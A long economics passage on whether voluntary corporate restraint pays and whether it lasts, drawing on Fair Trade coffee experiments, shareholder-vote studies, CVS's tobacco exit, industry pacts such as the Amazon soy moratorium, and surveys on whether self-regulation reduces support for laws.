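Friedman's argument leaves managers more freedom than it first seems to. He wanted them to follow the basic rules of society, which he took to include "ethical custom" as well as law. If custom condemns advertising to small children, a cereal maker that stops advertising to them is only following the rules. But Friedman does not explain how a manager should distinguish custom from personal opinion.

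Bénabou and Tirole describe three cases. In the first, restraint raises long-run profit, and the firm only needs managers patient enough to wait for it. In the second, customers, staff or investors want the firm to behave well and accept higher prices, lower wages or lower returns in exchange, so managers are spending these people's money with their consent. In the third, managers or directors restrain the firm because they personally want to, and the owners bear the cost. Friedman's complaint applies only to the third case.

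We can't tell from a fall in profit alone whether owners bear the cost of restraint. Suppose a firm earns 100 million a year and its investors require a 10% return, so it is worth 1 billion. It then gives up a practice that earned 10 million a year. If investors don't care about the practice, the firm is now worth 900 million and its owners have lost 100 million. But if they dislike the practice enough to accept a 9% return from a firm without it, the firm is still worth 1 billion (90 million divided by 0.09).

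### What coffee drinkers paid for

Surveys tend to exaggerate what customers will pay, because people like to give answers that make them look generous. In a 2006 survey, more than three-quarters of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade coffee. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, tested what shoppers do with their own money.

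The Fair Trade label requires that farmers receive a minimum price, and that their farms use no forced or child labour and limit hazardous chemicals. A coffee company that adopts it gives up some cheaper sources of beans. Drinkers cannot taste the difference, and most of the benefit goes to people they will never meet.

The experiments, run in 2008 and 2009, tested two coffees that shoppers scooped from bins in 26 stores of an American grocery chain. Half the stores put a Fair Trade label on the bins. The others used a similar label that showed only the supplier's brand, in case shoppers responded to any new sticker. After four weeks, the stores swapped labels so the researchers could compare each store with itself. The two coffees sold almost 10% better with the Fair Trade label.

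An increase of that size could cover a modest cost. If the chain earned $3 on each pound, selling 110 pounds instead of 100 would let it pay about 27 cents more per pound for the beans and still earn as much. When the researchers wrote up their results a few years later, Fair Trade buyers had to pay farmers 20 cents a pound above the market price.

But some of the extra sales probably replaced sales from the chain's other bins. Sales of an unlabelled darker roast fell by about 9%, and total sales from the bins rose by only 1.6%, which could have been chance. A shop that sells both kinds of coffee therefore gains much less from the label than it would if all the labelled coffee's extra sales were new.

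In a second experiment, Hainmueller and colleagues had the stores charge a dollar more per pound, with a label linking the higher price to Fair Trade. The results for the two coffees were very different:

| | French roast | Coffee blend |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual price per pound** | $11.99 | $10.99 |
| **Price in the experiment** | $12.99 | $11.99 |
| **Change in sales** | About 2% more | Over 30% less |
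| **Approximate change in a store's weekly revenue** | $22 more | $24 less |

The last row applies these changes to the stores' average weekly sales of about 17 pounds of French roast and 9 pounds of the blend. The higher price brought in almost no extra revenue across both coffees, although the stores needed to buy slightly less coffee. The chain would have done better to raise the price of the French roast alone.

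The French roast result is imprecise, consistent with anything from a fall in sales of about 13% to a rise of 18%. But even a 13% fall would be mild. Judging by how shoppers had reacted to past discounts, the same price rise without the label would have cut sales by about a third.

These shoppers were also unusually receptive. The chain charged relatively high prices and had a reputation for supporting social causes. In a survey at the stores, 90% of shoppers knew what the label meant, while national surveys from around then found that only 23% to 39% of Americans recognised it. But the experiments took place during a severe recession, when people were watching prices closely.

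The label also solves much of the problem that buyers can't see whether a firm is restraining itself, because an outside organisation inspects the farms. The watchmaker that promises not to sell health data would probably find it harder to charge extra without similar inspections.

### Why profitable firms' restraint proves little

Researchers can't easily run such an experiment on a whole company. Comparing the profits of restrained firms with those of other firms instead can give the wrong answer, even if every figure is correct.

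Suppose restraint costs a firm 10 million a year and brings in nothing. Ten firms earn 120 million a year each, and ten others earn 60 million. Managers at the richer firms feel they can afford to behave well, so all ten restrain themselves, while the poorer firms don't. The restrained firms now earn 110 million each, 50 million more than the others. Comparing the two groups would make restraint appear to add 50 million a year to a firm's earnings, even though it reduces them by 10 million.

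Good management could produce the same pattern if capable managers tend both to raise profits and to avoid scandals. The pattern could also arise because firms that lose little by restraining themselves are more likely to do it. Following the same firms over time helps only partly, because managers may restrain a firm just when they expect several good years.

The error can also make restraint look less profitable than it is. King and Lenox found that dirtier chemical firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and a firm in trouble may adopt restraint to repair its reputation. If its profits then stay low, restraint will seem to be the cause. To measure the effect, researchers need cases in which some firms adopt restraint and others don't for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

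### Investors and the narrow votes

Flammer (2015), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?*, tested whether restraint pays using votes on shareholder proposals about social and environmental issues. A company where 51% of votes favour such a proposal should be much like one where 49% do, so whether the proposal passes is nearly a matter of luck. If investors expect the proposal to raise profits, shares should do better at companies where it narrowly passes than at those where it narrowly fails. Economists call this comparison of outcomes just above and just below a threshold a regression discontinuity design.

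Flammer found that on the day of the vote, shares in companies where a proposal narrowly passed did 0.92% better than shares in companies where one narrowly failed. In *The impact of ESG on financial performance*, Xu, Hou and colleagues applied the same approach to data from 2006 to 2018 and found a gain of 1.22%.

Both results depend on luck deciding close votes, but *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?* (Bach and Metzger, 2019) found that it often doesn't. If it did, about as many proposals would narrowly pass as narrowly fail. In a sample from 2003 to 2016, management won far more of the close votes than activists did. Companies where a proposal narrowly passed may therefore be unusual. For example, their managers may have made little effort to stop it because they expected it to do no harm.

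The latest evidence is even less favourable. In *Does CSR Improve Financial Performance?*, Berkovitch, King and Valentini (2026) repeated Flammer's analysis and two related ones, then added more years of data and applied each company's own rule for passing a proposal. Earlier researchers had assumed a simple majority was always enough.

The rule for counting abstentions can decide a close vote. Suppose 49 of every 100 votes are for a proposal, 46 are against and 5 are abstentions. The proposal passes with 51.6% support if the company ignores abstentions, but fails with 49% if it counts them as votes against. Few social proposals come close to passing, so putting even a handful of companies in the wrong group can change the findings.

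Berkovitch and colleagues found no consistent evidence that investors revalued companies in either direction. This removes what had looked like the best stock-market evidence that responsible behaviour pays. But it doesn't show that owners lose, because the study had so few close votes that it could have missed a modest gain or loss. Even a true effect of zero would be ambiguous, since the firm that gave up 10 million a year kept its full value when its investors were willing to accept a lower return.

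The votes are also an imperfect test of voluntary restraint. Many proposals are only requests for the company to publish information, and managers can usually ignore the result. When a proposal wins about half the votes, shareholders are divided over it, so its effect on profit may be small or hard to predict. Proposals that most shareholders reject might cost the company far more.

Such votes do not answer Friedman's objection either. He applied it to shareholders who press a company to pursue social aims, because if they succeed, they make the other shareholders contribute against their will. If holders of 51% of the shares vote to give up 10 million a year, the holders of the other 49% bear 4.9 million of it.

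### Penalties depend on who was harmed

Restraint could also pay by sparing a firm the losses that less careful firms suffer. When the press reports that a company has broken the law, its shares usually fall. Part of the fall reflects the fines, damages and clean-up costs that investors expect. The rest measures lost reputation, because investors also expect customers, suppliers and lenders to leave or demand better terms.

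The economist Jonathan Karpoff and two co-authors studied American companies caught inflating their accounts. They found that about two-thirds of the fall in the companies' value came from lost reputation, and that this loss was more than seven times the legal penalties. Most of the rest came from share prices correcting after having been too high. Karpoff and John Lott had earlier studied corporate fraud, including fraud against customers, and also found that firms lost far more through damage to their reputation than through fines.

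By contrast, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they incurred in legal penalties, with little sign of any further loss. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation.

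In the cases with known penalties, fines, damages and clean-up costs averaged 2.26% of the company's value, while its shares lost an average of only 0.62%. The penalties were more than large enough to explain the fall, leaving no additional loss to attribute to reputation. The two averages aren't perfectly comparable, because investors may have expected some of the penalties before the first report. But Karpoff and colleagues also found that companies with larger legal penalties lost more market value, as one would expect if investors cared mainly about the law.

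Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed this result and found the same pattern in violations after 2000. Share prices fell by less than they had after earlier violations, and the average loss of reputation was again too small to distinguish from zero. Wehrly worked on both studies, so this is not a fully independent check.

The contrast probably arises because only some victims do business with the firm. An investor who has read false accounts will demand a higher return, and a customer whose watch leaked private data can buy another brand. People downstream of a steel mill may have no dealings with it, and its customers get the same steel whether or not the river is clean.

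Restraint that protects customers or investors should therefore be easier to make profitable, provided they can find out about it. If restraint protects only outsiders, someone usually has to give the firm another reason to adopt it, such as the threat of a law.

The coffee experiment is a partial exception, because shoppers paid to benefit farmers. But the label was in front of them when they chose, and helping cost at most a dollar a pound. Someone who reads about a chemical spill may never knowingly buy anything from the company. Activists can sometimes link a company's conduct to something people buy, as Greenpeace did when German drivers avoided Shell.

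The pollution studies examine illegal acts, so they probably overstate the punishment for lawful ones. A company that harms outsiders without breaking the law pays no fine. If the harm doesn't damage its reputation either, the company saves nothing by giving up the practice, unless activists or legislators take up the issue.

### Fewer visits from the inspector

Even without a change in the law, regulators can reward restraint by inspecting a firm less often. Christopher Decker found in 2005 that American regulators made fewer inspections of plants that had voluntarily cut their toxic releases. In 2008, Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam found that companies in the Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme also received fewer inspections.

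An agency with few inspectors should send them where they are most likely to find violations, so it has reason to inspect a plant less often after the plant cuts its pollution, even if it doesn't intend to do the firm a favour. The firm saves money whatever the agency's motive, but it would lose that saving if inspectors came to doubt that its restraint was real.

Membership of the 33/50 programme was weak proof of that. If Vidovic and Khanna are right that plants' commitments under the programme did not affect their releases, some companies may have had fewer inspections mainly because they signed up.

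The saving from avoided inspections is probably small compared with the cost of serious restraint. Suppose an inspection takes up 50,000 of staff time and brings a one-in-ten chance of a 500,000 fine, so avoiding it saves 100,000 on average. A company with 20 plants that avoids one inspection a year at each would save 2 million a year. That is a good return if restraint costs 1 million a year, but it covers only a fifth of the cost if restraint costs 10 million.

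### CVS gives up cigarettes

In February 2014, CVS, one of the two largest American pharmacy chains, announced that it would stop selling tobacco. It removed cigarettes from its more than 7,000 stores that September, a month ahead of schedule. Its main rival, Walgreens, kept selling them.

CVS expected that ending tobacco sales would lose it about $2 billion in sales a year, including other items that smokers bought on the same visit. That was less than 2% of its 2013 sales of about $127 billion. The company put the lost profit at about 17 cents a share, or roughly $200 million a year. If that loss continued indefinitely, its present value at 10% interest would be about $2 billion, so the decision was a sacrifice unless somebody compensated CVS.

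In the following months, non-prescription sales at the established stores fell. But the company's total sales rose to about $139 billion in 2014 and $153 billion in 2015, and its share price rose about a third in 2014. Supporters of corporate responsibility could cite these figures as proof that restraint pays.

They prove very little, because most of CVS's revenue came from prescriptions and from managing drug benefits for employers and insurers, and those businesses were growing anyway. CVS might have grown just as fast if it had kept selling cigarettes, and kept the $200 million a year as well.

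Employers and insurers are still the customers who would most plausibly pay CVS for its restraint. CVS argued that selling tobacco was inconsistent with its role in health care, and it changed its name to CVS Health on the day it stopped. Later that year, it began offering clients a drug plan under which patients could be charged extra for filling prescriptions at shops that sold tobacco. The plan gave CVS a way to use its restraint to compete with rivals that had not followed it.

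To break even, CVS would have needed about $200 million a year in extra profit from such clients. On sales of $139 billion, that is about 14 cents in every $100, far too little to detect in the company's accounts. The share price on the day of the announcement is no more informative. If investors had expected CVS to recover nothing, a permanent loss of 17 cents a share each year would have cut the share price of roughly $65 by about $1.70, or 2.6%. The shares fell by about 1%, an ordinary day's movement for a single company.

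CVS's decision to stop selling cigarettes could therefore fit any of Bénabou and Tirole's three cases. The company may have made a good long-term investment in its health business, or acted for clients and investors who disliked tobacco. Its chief executive, Larry Merlo, had trained as a pharmacist and may also have been glad to stop the sales regardless of who bore the cost.

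## Do pacts survive when one firm can gain by leaving?

CVS stopped selling cigarettes on its own, so no rival could undo its promise. A pact is more fragile because each member can gain by leaving while the others stay. Fear of retaliation was enough to keep the cereal makers in their pact at any ordinary interest rate, but some real pacts have lasted for decades and then collapsed within months.

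### Spirits return to the air

American distillers gave up radio advertising in 1936, three years after Prohibition ended, and television advertising in 1948. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*, they were politically vulnerable and offered the radio ban as a conciliatory gesture. They later treated television as an extension of radio. Brewers and winemakers faced less hostility and made no such promise.

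The distillers later lost market share to beer. Thomas Hemphill reports in Regulation (1998) that American sales of spirits fell from about 200 million cases in 1979 to 135 million in 1996. Spirits' share of the alcohol market dropped from 44% in 1970 to 29% in 1995, while beer's rose from 45% to 59%.

A shrinking market makes a pact harder to sustain because its members have less future profit to protect. For the cereal makers, the effect was small. Sales fell by about 2.3% a year, which at 10% interest lowers the effective discount factor from 0.91 to 0.89, still far above the 0.5 needed to sustain the pact.

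Competition from beer probably mattered more, because it changed how much the distillers could gain if they all advertised. Suppose a television campaign costs each distiller 10 million a year, and the campaigns cancel out among the distillers but win over some beer drinkers. If those drinkers are worth 4 million a year to each distiller, the pact saves each one 6 million, but if they are worth 14 million, it costs each one 4 million. In the second case the distillers no longer face a prisoner's dilemma, because they would all be better off without the pact.

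Television may not have been the real cause of the distillers' decline. Industry analysts also blamed healthier lifestyles, drink-driving laws and a shift in taste towards weaker drinks. But the pact depended on what distillers believed, and Seagram, one of the largest, believed that television would help. In a 27-page memorandum in the autumn of 1995, its executives planned to move onto cable and local stations without announcing that they were leaving the pact.

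Seagram first showed a commercial for its Crown Royal whisky on a cable channel in March 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram to Air Liquor Commercial* (1996). In June, it showed the commercial on a station in Corpus Christi, Texas. Two other distillers soon took steps towards advertising on television too. On 7 November, the trade association's policy board, whose eight members represented about 90% of the spirits sold in the country, voted unanimously to end the ban.

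In a prisoner's dilemma, the loyal firms would have wanted Seagram back in the pact. The unanimous vote suggests that they no longer thought the pact was good for them, although they may just have seen no point in keeping it without Seagram. A month before the vote, United Distillers had told The Christian Science Monitor that it had no plans to advertise on television but fully supported Seagram's right to do so. That statement better fits the idea that the firms no longer valued the pact. It also means that the usual punishment, in which rivals start advertising too, would not have deterred Seagram.

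### A threat that no longer worked

The prospect of a law did little to keep Seagram in the pact either. In June 1996, Representative Joseph Kennedy proposed to write the distillers' voluntary ban into law. The law would only have required Seagram to do what it had already done for 48 years, so the threat gave it little reason not to break the pact. A threatened law protects a pact only if it would leave the members worse off than the pact does.

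In May, Kennedy had also proposed restricting television commercials for all alcoholic drinks between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. Brewers spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995 and had far more to lose than distillers. Hemphill reports that some analysts thought the distillers would gain either way, because a crackdown on all alcohol advertising would hurt beer most.

The threat weakened further in May 1996, when the US Supreme Court struck down Rhode Island's restrictions on advertising liquor prices. Hemphill judged that a complete ban on broadcast advertising for spirits would probably not survive a similar challenge, and he calls the ruling a major stimulus for the November repeal. The ruling cannot explain why Seagram left, because by then the company had already shown its first commercial, following a plan it made the year before.

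### Broadcasters keep part of the ban alive

Spirits advertising stayed off most American television after the pact ended. ABC, CBS and Fox said they would refuse the commercials, and NBC advised its stations to do the same. In early 1998, only about 50 local and cable stations were showing them. The Los Angeles Times' *Seagram to Continue TV-Radio Advertising* reports that Seagram had to look for independent stations in smaller markets.

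Broadcasters had more to lose than distillers. They feared that a public outcry over spirits advertising would lead to limits on beer commercials, which brought them much more money. The chairman of Black Entertainment Television, which did accept spirits advertising, suspected that other broadcasters wanted to please the Federal Communications Commission. The commission was then deciding whether broadcasters should pay for new digital channels, and its chairman had urged them to reject spirits commercials.

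NBC changed its mind in December 2001 and made a deal with Diageo, a British spirits company. For the first four months, Diageo would show only messages against alcohol abuse, according to *NBC ditches plan to run liquor commercials* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2002). After that, every fifth commercial would carry such a message. All would run after 9 p.m. or during late-night programmes. A Smirnoff advertisement during *Saturday Night Live* was the first for spirits on network television in more than 50 years.

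In March 2002, NBC abandoned its plan to air liquor ads after the commerce committees of both houses of Congress asked it to reconsider or risk having to explain its policy at hearings. Congress would have struggled to defend a ban in court, but it could still pressure a network that depended on government goodwill. Resistance faded over the next two decades, and in 2023 Crown Royal advertised during the Super Bowl.

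### Japanese engines and German top speeds

Japanese carmakers agreed in 1989 to limit cars built for the home market to 280 PS (276 brake horsepower). Car Throttle's *The Japanese Gentleman's Agreement Explained* says they wanted to avoid competing on power when more than 10,000 people a year were dying on Japan's roads and the highest speed limit was 100 km/h.

Many of the fastest cars were more powerful than their makers admitted. Estimates for Nissan's Skyline GT-R range from about 300 bhp for an early version to over 350 for a later one. Mitsubishi officially rated one of its sports cars at 276 bhp in Japan and 320 bhp in the United States, though the two versions were mechanically identical.

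Rival carmakers almost certainly noticed this, since a workshop can measure a car's power on a rolling road, but they seem to have tolerated it. The pact still kept them from competing over the figures in their brochures, which may have been what they valued most. But as actual power crept up, the pact did less for road safety, its public justification.

The false figures also made the pact easy to abandon, because a rival could respond to an open breach at once by advertising a figure closer to the truth. That breach came on 7 October 2004, when Honda launched the Legend, a luxury saloon advertised at 300 PS, aiming to sell only 500 a month in Japan (Honda 2004). People had long presumed that the other makers would quickly follow whoever went first, according to a *Car and Driver* article from that year quoted in The Autopian's *Electric Family Cars Are Becoming Too Powerful*.

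After the Legend exceeded the pact's power limit, other members followed. Mitsubishi's next Evo officially had 284 bhp, and Nissan launched a GT-R with 473 bhp in 2007. Subaru had earlier sold a car as powerful as the Legend without ending the pact, because the members exempted special models built by their in-house tuning divisions. By the early 2000s, European and American makers outside the pact were also advertising much higher power figures for the cars that competed with Japan's sports cars.

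German carmakers' informal limit of 250 km/h has lasted much longer. In *Why Did So Many German Performance Cars Cap Their Top Speed* (2026), Badree traces it back more than four decades and says the makers hoped to prevent compulsory speed limits on the autobahn. German politicians and environmental groups still call for such limits, so the makers still have the same reason to keep the pact.

Members also have little reason to quit the pact, because it openly allows exceptions. BMW and Mercedes-Benz sell packages that raise the limit on some of their fastest models. Suppose a carmaker could earn an extra 10 million a year by ignoring the limit altogether, and already earns 8 million of that by selling these packages. It would gain only 2 million a year by leaving. The exceptions also make the pact less useful, since they let some cars go faster than the limit.

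### Ratings that shops and console makers enforce

American video game companies have jointly restrained themselves since 1994. Senators had threatened to regulate the industry after hearings on violent games such as *Mortal Kombat*. Nintendo had already tried restraint alone by having the blood removed from its version of *Mortal Kombat*, but Sega's bloodier version outsold it. The companies then set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which rates each game by the age it suits. Publishers can still make violent games, but they have to submit them for rating and label them.

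The law does not require video games to be rated, but Nintendo, Sony and Microsoft do not allow unrated games on their consoles, and most large retailers will not stock them. A publisher that leaves the rating system therefore loses most of its console sales immediately. Suppose it expects to earn 20 million from a game and would earn 1 million more if it could sell the game without a rating. Even if it cares little about future profits, it gains nothing by refusing a rating, because the console makers and most large retailers would reject the game before it went on sale.

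Console makers can be strict because each sells hundreds of games. Turning one away costs a console maker little, while a scandal over one game could harm its whole business. The cereal makers, by contrast, could punish a breach only by returning to a costly advertising contest.

Shops had to do more than stock rated games. They also had to refuse to sell those rated M, for players aged 17 and over, to children. The Federal Trade Commission tested this by sending unaccompanied teenagers aged 13 to 16 to buy them:

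| Survey | Teenagers who managed to buy an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2006 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| Published in 2011 | 13% |
| Published in 2013 | 13% |

Six years after the ratings began, shops were still selling to 85% of the teenagers, so a gatekeeper's formal role is not enough. Shops became stricter while the commission was publishing the results and several states were passing laws against selling violent games to minors. Music shops improved much less, and in the last survey 47% of the teenagers could still buy albums with an explicit-lyrics warning.

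The legal threat largely disappeared in June 2011, when the Supreme Court struck down California's law against selling violent games to minors. The next survey, taken about a year later, found no increase in these sales. That is only one survey, but it suggests that checking ages had become a routine that shops did not drop as soon as the threat receded.

The system has also survived hidden breaches. In 2005, players unlocked a sex scene that the makers of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* had left in the game's code. The rating board changed the game's rating to Adults Only, large retailers stopped selling it, and the publisher had to cut its sales forecast. The ratings are weaker where no gatekeeper requires them, as with many computer games sold online.

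### The Amazon soy moratorium

Soy traders themselves enforced the Amazon soy moratorium. ABC News' *Brazilian state law overturns soy moratorium that helped curb Amazon deforestation* recounts that a 2006 Greenpeace investigation linked soy from illegally cleared land to Cargill, Bunge and ADM. The traders agreed to stop buying soy from newly cleared parts of the Amazon, and the pact eventually covered all land cleared after July 2008. They had to stop buying from farms that broke the rule, and independent auditors checked their supplier lists every year, according to NewsNation's *Brazil soy industry’s exit from moratorium on using Amazon land*.

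Deforestation fell by 69% between 2009 and 2022 in the municipalities that the pact monitored, while the area planted with soy in the Amazon rose by 344%, mostly on former cattle pasture. Some of that fall probably had other causes. ABC News' *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium* (2026) describes a study in *Science* which estimated that the pact reduced deforestation by 35% in at-risk areas during its first decade. According to a study that the farm lobby submitted to the Supreme Court, the pact had no effect, but experts who spoke to Repórter Brasil for *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (2026) dispute that study's methods.

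Farmers bore much of the cost, although they had not made the promise. Brazilian law generally requires landowners in the Amazon to preserve 80% of their land and lets them clear the rest, but the traders would not buy soy grown on any newly cleared land. Farmers could not easily sell elsewhere because the pact included most of the big buyers, so they turned to politicians.

In 2024, Mato Grosso, the largest soy-producing state, passed a law denying tax breaks and public land to companies that took part in such agreements. *Inicial ADI 7774* (2025), a petition asking the Supreme Court to strike down the law, says the law's declared aim was to end the moratorium. Rondônia, Tocantins and Maranhão passed similar laws, according to Valor International.

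The traders were also accused of acting as a cartel. In August 2025, CADE, Brazil's competition authority, opened a case against two trade associations and 30 trading companies, which faced fines of up to 20% of their yearly turnover. CADE ordered them to stop sharing information about soy purchases and to stop the audits. A court suspended the order a week later. In September, CADE's tribunal upheld the order but delayed it until the start of 2026. The commissioner in charge of the case argued that rivals can weaken competition by exchanging information about suppliers and volumes, even if they never discuss prices.

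The order would have removed the audits and shared lists that made the pact enforceable. Each trader could still have checked its own suppliers, but it could not have known whether its rivals were doing the same. Just Drinks' *Brazil judge suspends move to halt soy moratorium* reports that Brazil's environment ministry defended the pact by arguing that its long life showed it was not a purchasing cartel. That argument is weak, because cartels can also last for decades.

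In November 2025, the Supreme Court (STF) suspended all cases about the pact but allowed Mato Grosso's tax law to take effect on 1 January 2026 (*ADI 7774 TPI / MT*, 2025). The judge in charge, Flávio Dino, reasoned that a state need not grant new tax benefits to companies that demand more than the law does (*ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT*, 2025).

The traders' association, ABIOVE, announced its withdrawal on 25 December, a week before the tax law took effect. Mongabay's *Soy giants drop Amazon no-deforestation pledge as subsidies come under threat* (2026) reports that ABIOVE's members include Cargill, ADM, Bunge, Louis Dreyfus and COFCO.

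Estimates of the tax breaks vary widely. According to The Star's *Soy trading firms to exit Amazon protection pact* (2025), state auditors put them at about 4.7 billion reais for all grain traders between 2019 and 2024, or roughly 0.8 billion a year, including about 1.5 billion each for ADM and Bunge. The president of Mato Grosso's soy farmers' association told the Associated Press that they were worth about 4 billion a year. The auditors' figure was preliminary, but the association had an interest in giving a high estimate.

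By the auditors' figures, ADM and Bunge each stood to lose tax breaks worth about 250 million reais (some $46 million) a year by staying. They presumably did not expect to lose much more than that in sales by leaving, although customers' demands had helped to create the pact. Possible antitrust fines gave them another reason to leave, so we cannot infer from the tax breaks alone how little they feared losing customers.

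A penalty for membership works differently from the temptation to free-ride. In the snack makers' example, each firm saved 3 million by joining once the other four had. If the government charged every member 4 million, each would leave even if it were certain the others would stay. The traders' pact could likewise fail even if they trusted one another.

On 12 August 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium was constitutional and ended the cases against it, including CADE's. It also let states keep denying tax breaks and land to companies that join such pacts. *STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições* (Macia, 2026) reports that Dino called this an "idea of balance", because companies may choose what they buy and states may choose whom they subsidise. Three judges thought the court should have let CADE decide whether the pact was valid. The court's president, Edson Fachin,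 accepted the pact but would have struck down the state laws because they penalise companies that protect more than they are required to.

The traders can therefore legally restore the pact, but only by giving up the tax breaks. ABIOVE welcomed the ruling but referred to the moratorium in the past tense, and the Mato Grosso farmers promised to fight any successor. At the end of November, *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (Garattoni, 2026) still described the pact as abandoned.

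### The conditions under which pacts unravel

| Pact | Competitors outside it | Could a member cheat unseen? | Who could refuse to deal with a firm that left? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American spirits | Brewers and winemakers | No | Broadcasters | Repealed in 1996 |
| Japanese engine power | Foreign carmakers | Yes, from ordinary buyers | Nobody | Collapsed in 2004 |
| German top speed | Porsche and foreign carmakers | Little need, given the exceptions | Nobody | Still in place |
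| American game ratings | Sellers of unrated computer games | Sometimes | Console makers and shops | Still in place |
| Amazon soy | Traders that never signed | Not easily, because of audits | Customers abroad | Traders left in 2026 |

A pact can survive even when some competitors stay outside it. Distillers kept theirs for almost half a century while brewers advertised freely, and left only after a long fall in sales had made the disadvantage hard to bear. An outsider does more damage if it can take the members' customers by using the practice they have given up, as Nestlé did when it advertised infant formula on television.

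A pact can last for years while its members secretly break it, as happened in Japan. These hidden breaches reduce what the pact achieves before they end it, so its survival is poor evidence that its members are still restraining themselves. If a firm then breaks the pact openly, even with a slow-selling saloon, the pact can end quickly because the members have little left to protect.

A fading legal threat seems to matter most where nothing else enforces the restraint. It helped end the distillers' pact, but shops kept refusing to sell M-rated games to most teenagers after the Supreme Court ruled out the law they feared. Broadcasters kept most spirits commercials off television even after the distillers gave up their pact. But such gatekeepers are reliable only while refusing costs them little. NBC accepted an attractive deal to run spirits commercials and backed out when Congress intervened,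 and the soy traders stopped policing farmers once doing so threatened the traders' tax breaks.

In each of these few well-known cases, several conditions changed at once, so the cases cannot show how much any one condition matters. Pacts that fail early or never start also leave fewer records. But the two surviving pacts both require little of their members. A German carmaker can sell a faster car to a customer who pays for it, and a game publisher can sell a violent game to any adult. A pact may therefore last partly because its members gave up little.

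## Does restraint hold off the law, and is the public better off?

German carmakers have capped most of their fastest cars at 250 km/h for decades, and much of the autobahn still has no speed limit. The cap may have helped prevent a general limit, but German governments might have chosen not to impose one anyway. Nobody can observe which laws would have passed if firms had not restrained themselves, so researchers have asked people whether restraint changes the laws they want, and checked whether firms restrain themselves more where a law seems more likely.

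### How activists, officials and voters respond

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz asked Americans about six possible environmental laws, such as a ban on selling bluefin tuna. People said whether they supported a law, then read about a voluntary step by the industry and answered again. In some versions every company took the step, and in others only half did. The size of the step also varied, with tuna companies, for example, agreeing to stay out of either 40% or 20% of the waters where the fish live.

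The table shows how much support for the laws changed, on a scale from 0 to 100, among supporters of the Audubon Society (a conservation group), people who had signed a climate petition, and government officials.

| | All firms, large step | All firms, small step | Half the firms, large step | Half the firms, small step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2,374 Audubon supporters** | −20 | −15 | −6 | −4 |
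| **1,722 petition signers** | −20 | −12 | −3 | −1 |
| **923 officials** | −12 | −8 | −2 | −1 |

A small step by a whole industry reduced support far more than a large step by half the firms. The researchers also surveyed 1,708 members of the public, who reacted more when all firms took part but did not distinguish between large and small steps.

Some of the small steps were very small. In the question about cars, the small step was a promise that every new car would reach 40 miles per gallon. Existing rules already required new cars and light trucks to average 38 or 39, and the proposed law would have required every new car to reach at least 60 by 2020.

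Another experiment, with 608 officials, varied the share of firms that joined in voluntary restraint. Support for a law fell by 4 points when 75% of firms joined, by 8 when 95% did, and by 14 when all did. The last 5% of firms made more difference than the 20% before them. The five snack makers' pact depended on the same pattern.

Lower support may be reasonable, since someone who wants a ban to save the tuna has less to gain from one if the companies already avoid 40% of its waters. I

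t is more worrying that the public reacted as strongly to small steps as to large ones, because a firm that can satisfy voters with a small step has no reason to take a large one. But each person saw only one size of step for each law, and few people know how much of the sea is already closed to tuna fishing, so they had little to compare 20% with.

The experiments probably overstate what a real promise would achieve. Participants had to assume that companies would keep their promises, and no campaigners were there to argue that the promises were inadequate. Only 9% of the officials invited to the first survey completed it, and three-quarters of those who did worked in local government, which has no say over national fuel standards.

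People might also have changed their answers because they noticed the researchers had asked the same question twice. The researchers checked this in 2018 with about 4,000 more people, some of whom answered only once, after reading about the voluntary step. The effects were about the same.

### Studies that found no effect or the opposite one

Later experiments used promises that real companies had made. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two with over 2,800 Americans. (ESG, short for environmental, social and governance, is the usual label for such corporate efforts.) In the first, reading about Coca-Cola's pledges to reduce plastic waste made no statistically significant difference to participants' support for laws requiring a refundable deposit on bottles. Those who read about the pledges thought better of the company but were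 no more likely to be persuaded by its position on such a law.

The second experiment concerned neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. Kim and colleagues chose the subject because the effect had been largest there in the earlier experiments. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts to limit the insecticides became slightly more supportive of a law, by about 3 points out of 100.

Two reactions seem to have had opposite effects on support for a law. Participants thought that Walmart was less likely to oppose one, which was associated with more support, but also that the problem was already being solved, which was associated with less.

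These results alone don't contradict the earlier experiments, since Coca-Cola and Walmart are single companies and the earlier effects were small even when half an industry took part. But Kim and colleagues also repeated the test in which a whole industry acts, and found no effect in their full sample. Among participants who passed a check question, support fell by less than 2 points. This seriously challenges the earlier result, at least for ordinary voters, though the repeat did not cover activists or officials.

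Other studies also suggest that news of corporate action can increase support for a law. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that when companies announced practices such as keeping hens out of cages, people could become more willing to require the same practices by law, depending on their political views.

Corporate action has similar opposing effects on support for climate policy. Ford School of Public Policy's *Private sector action may be linchpin to conservative support on climate change* describes an experiment in which news of companies' efforts made conservatives and moderates less worried about the climate. That reduced their support for government policies, but other effects of the same news cancelled this out.

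People may also be harder to sway when a real vote is coming. *Is Sustainable Finance a Dangerous Placebo?* (2023) reports an experiment with 2,051 Swiss residents around a referendum on a climate law. The chance to invest in a climate-conscious fund did not reduce their support for the law, although they seemed to overestimate how much good the fund would do. The experiment was about people's own savings, so it is only indirect evidence about restraint by firms.

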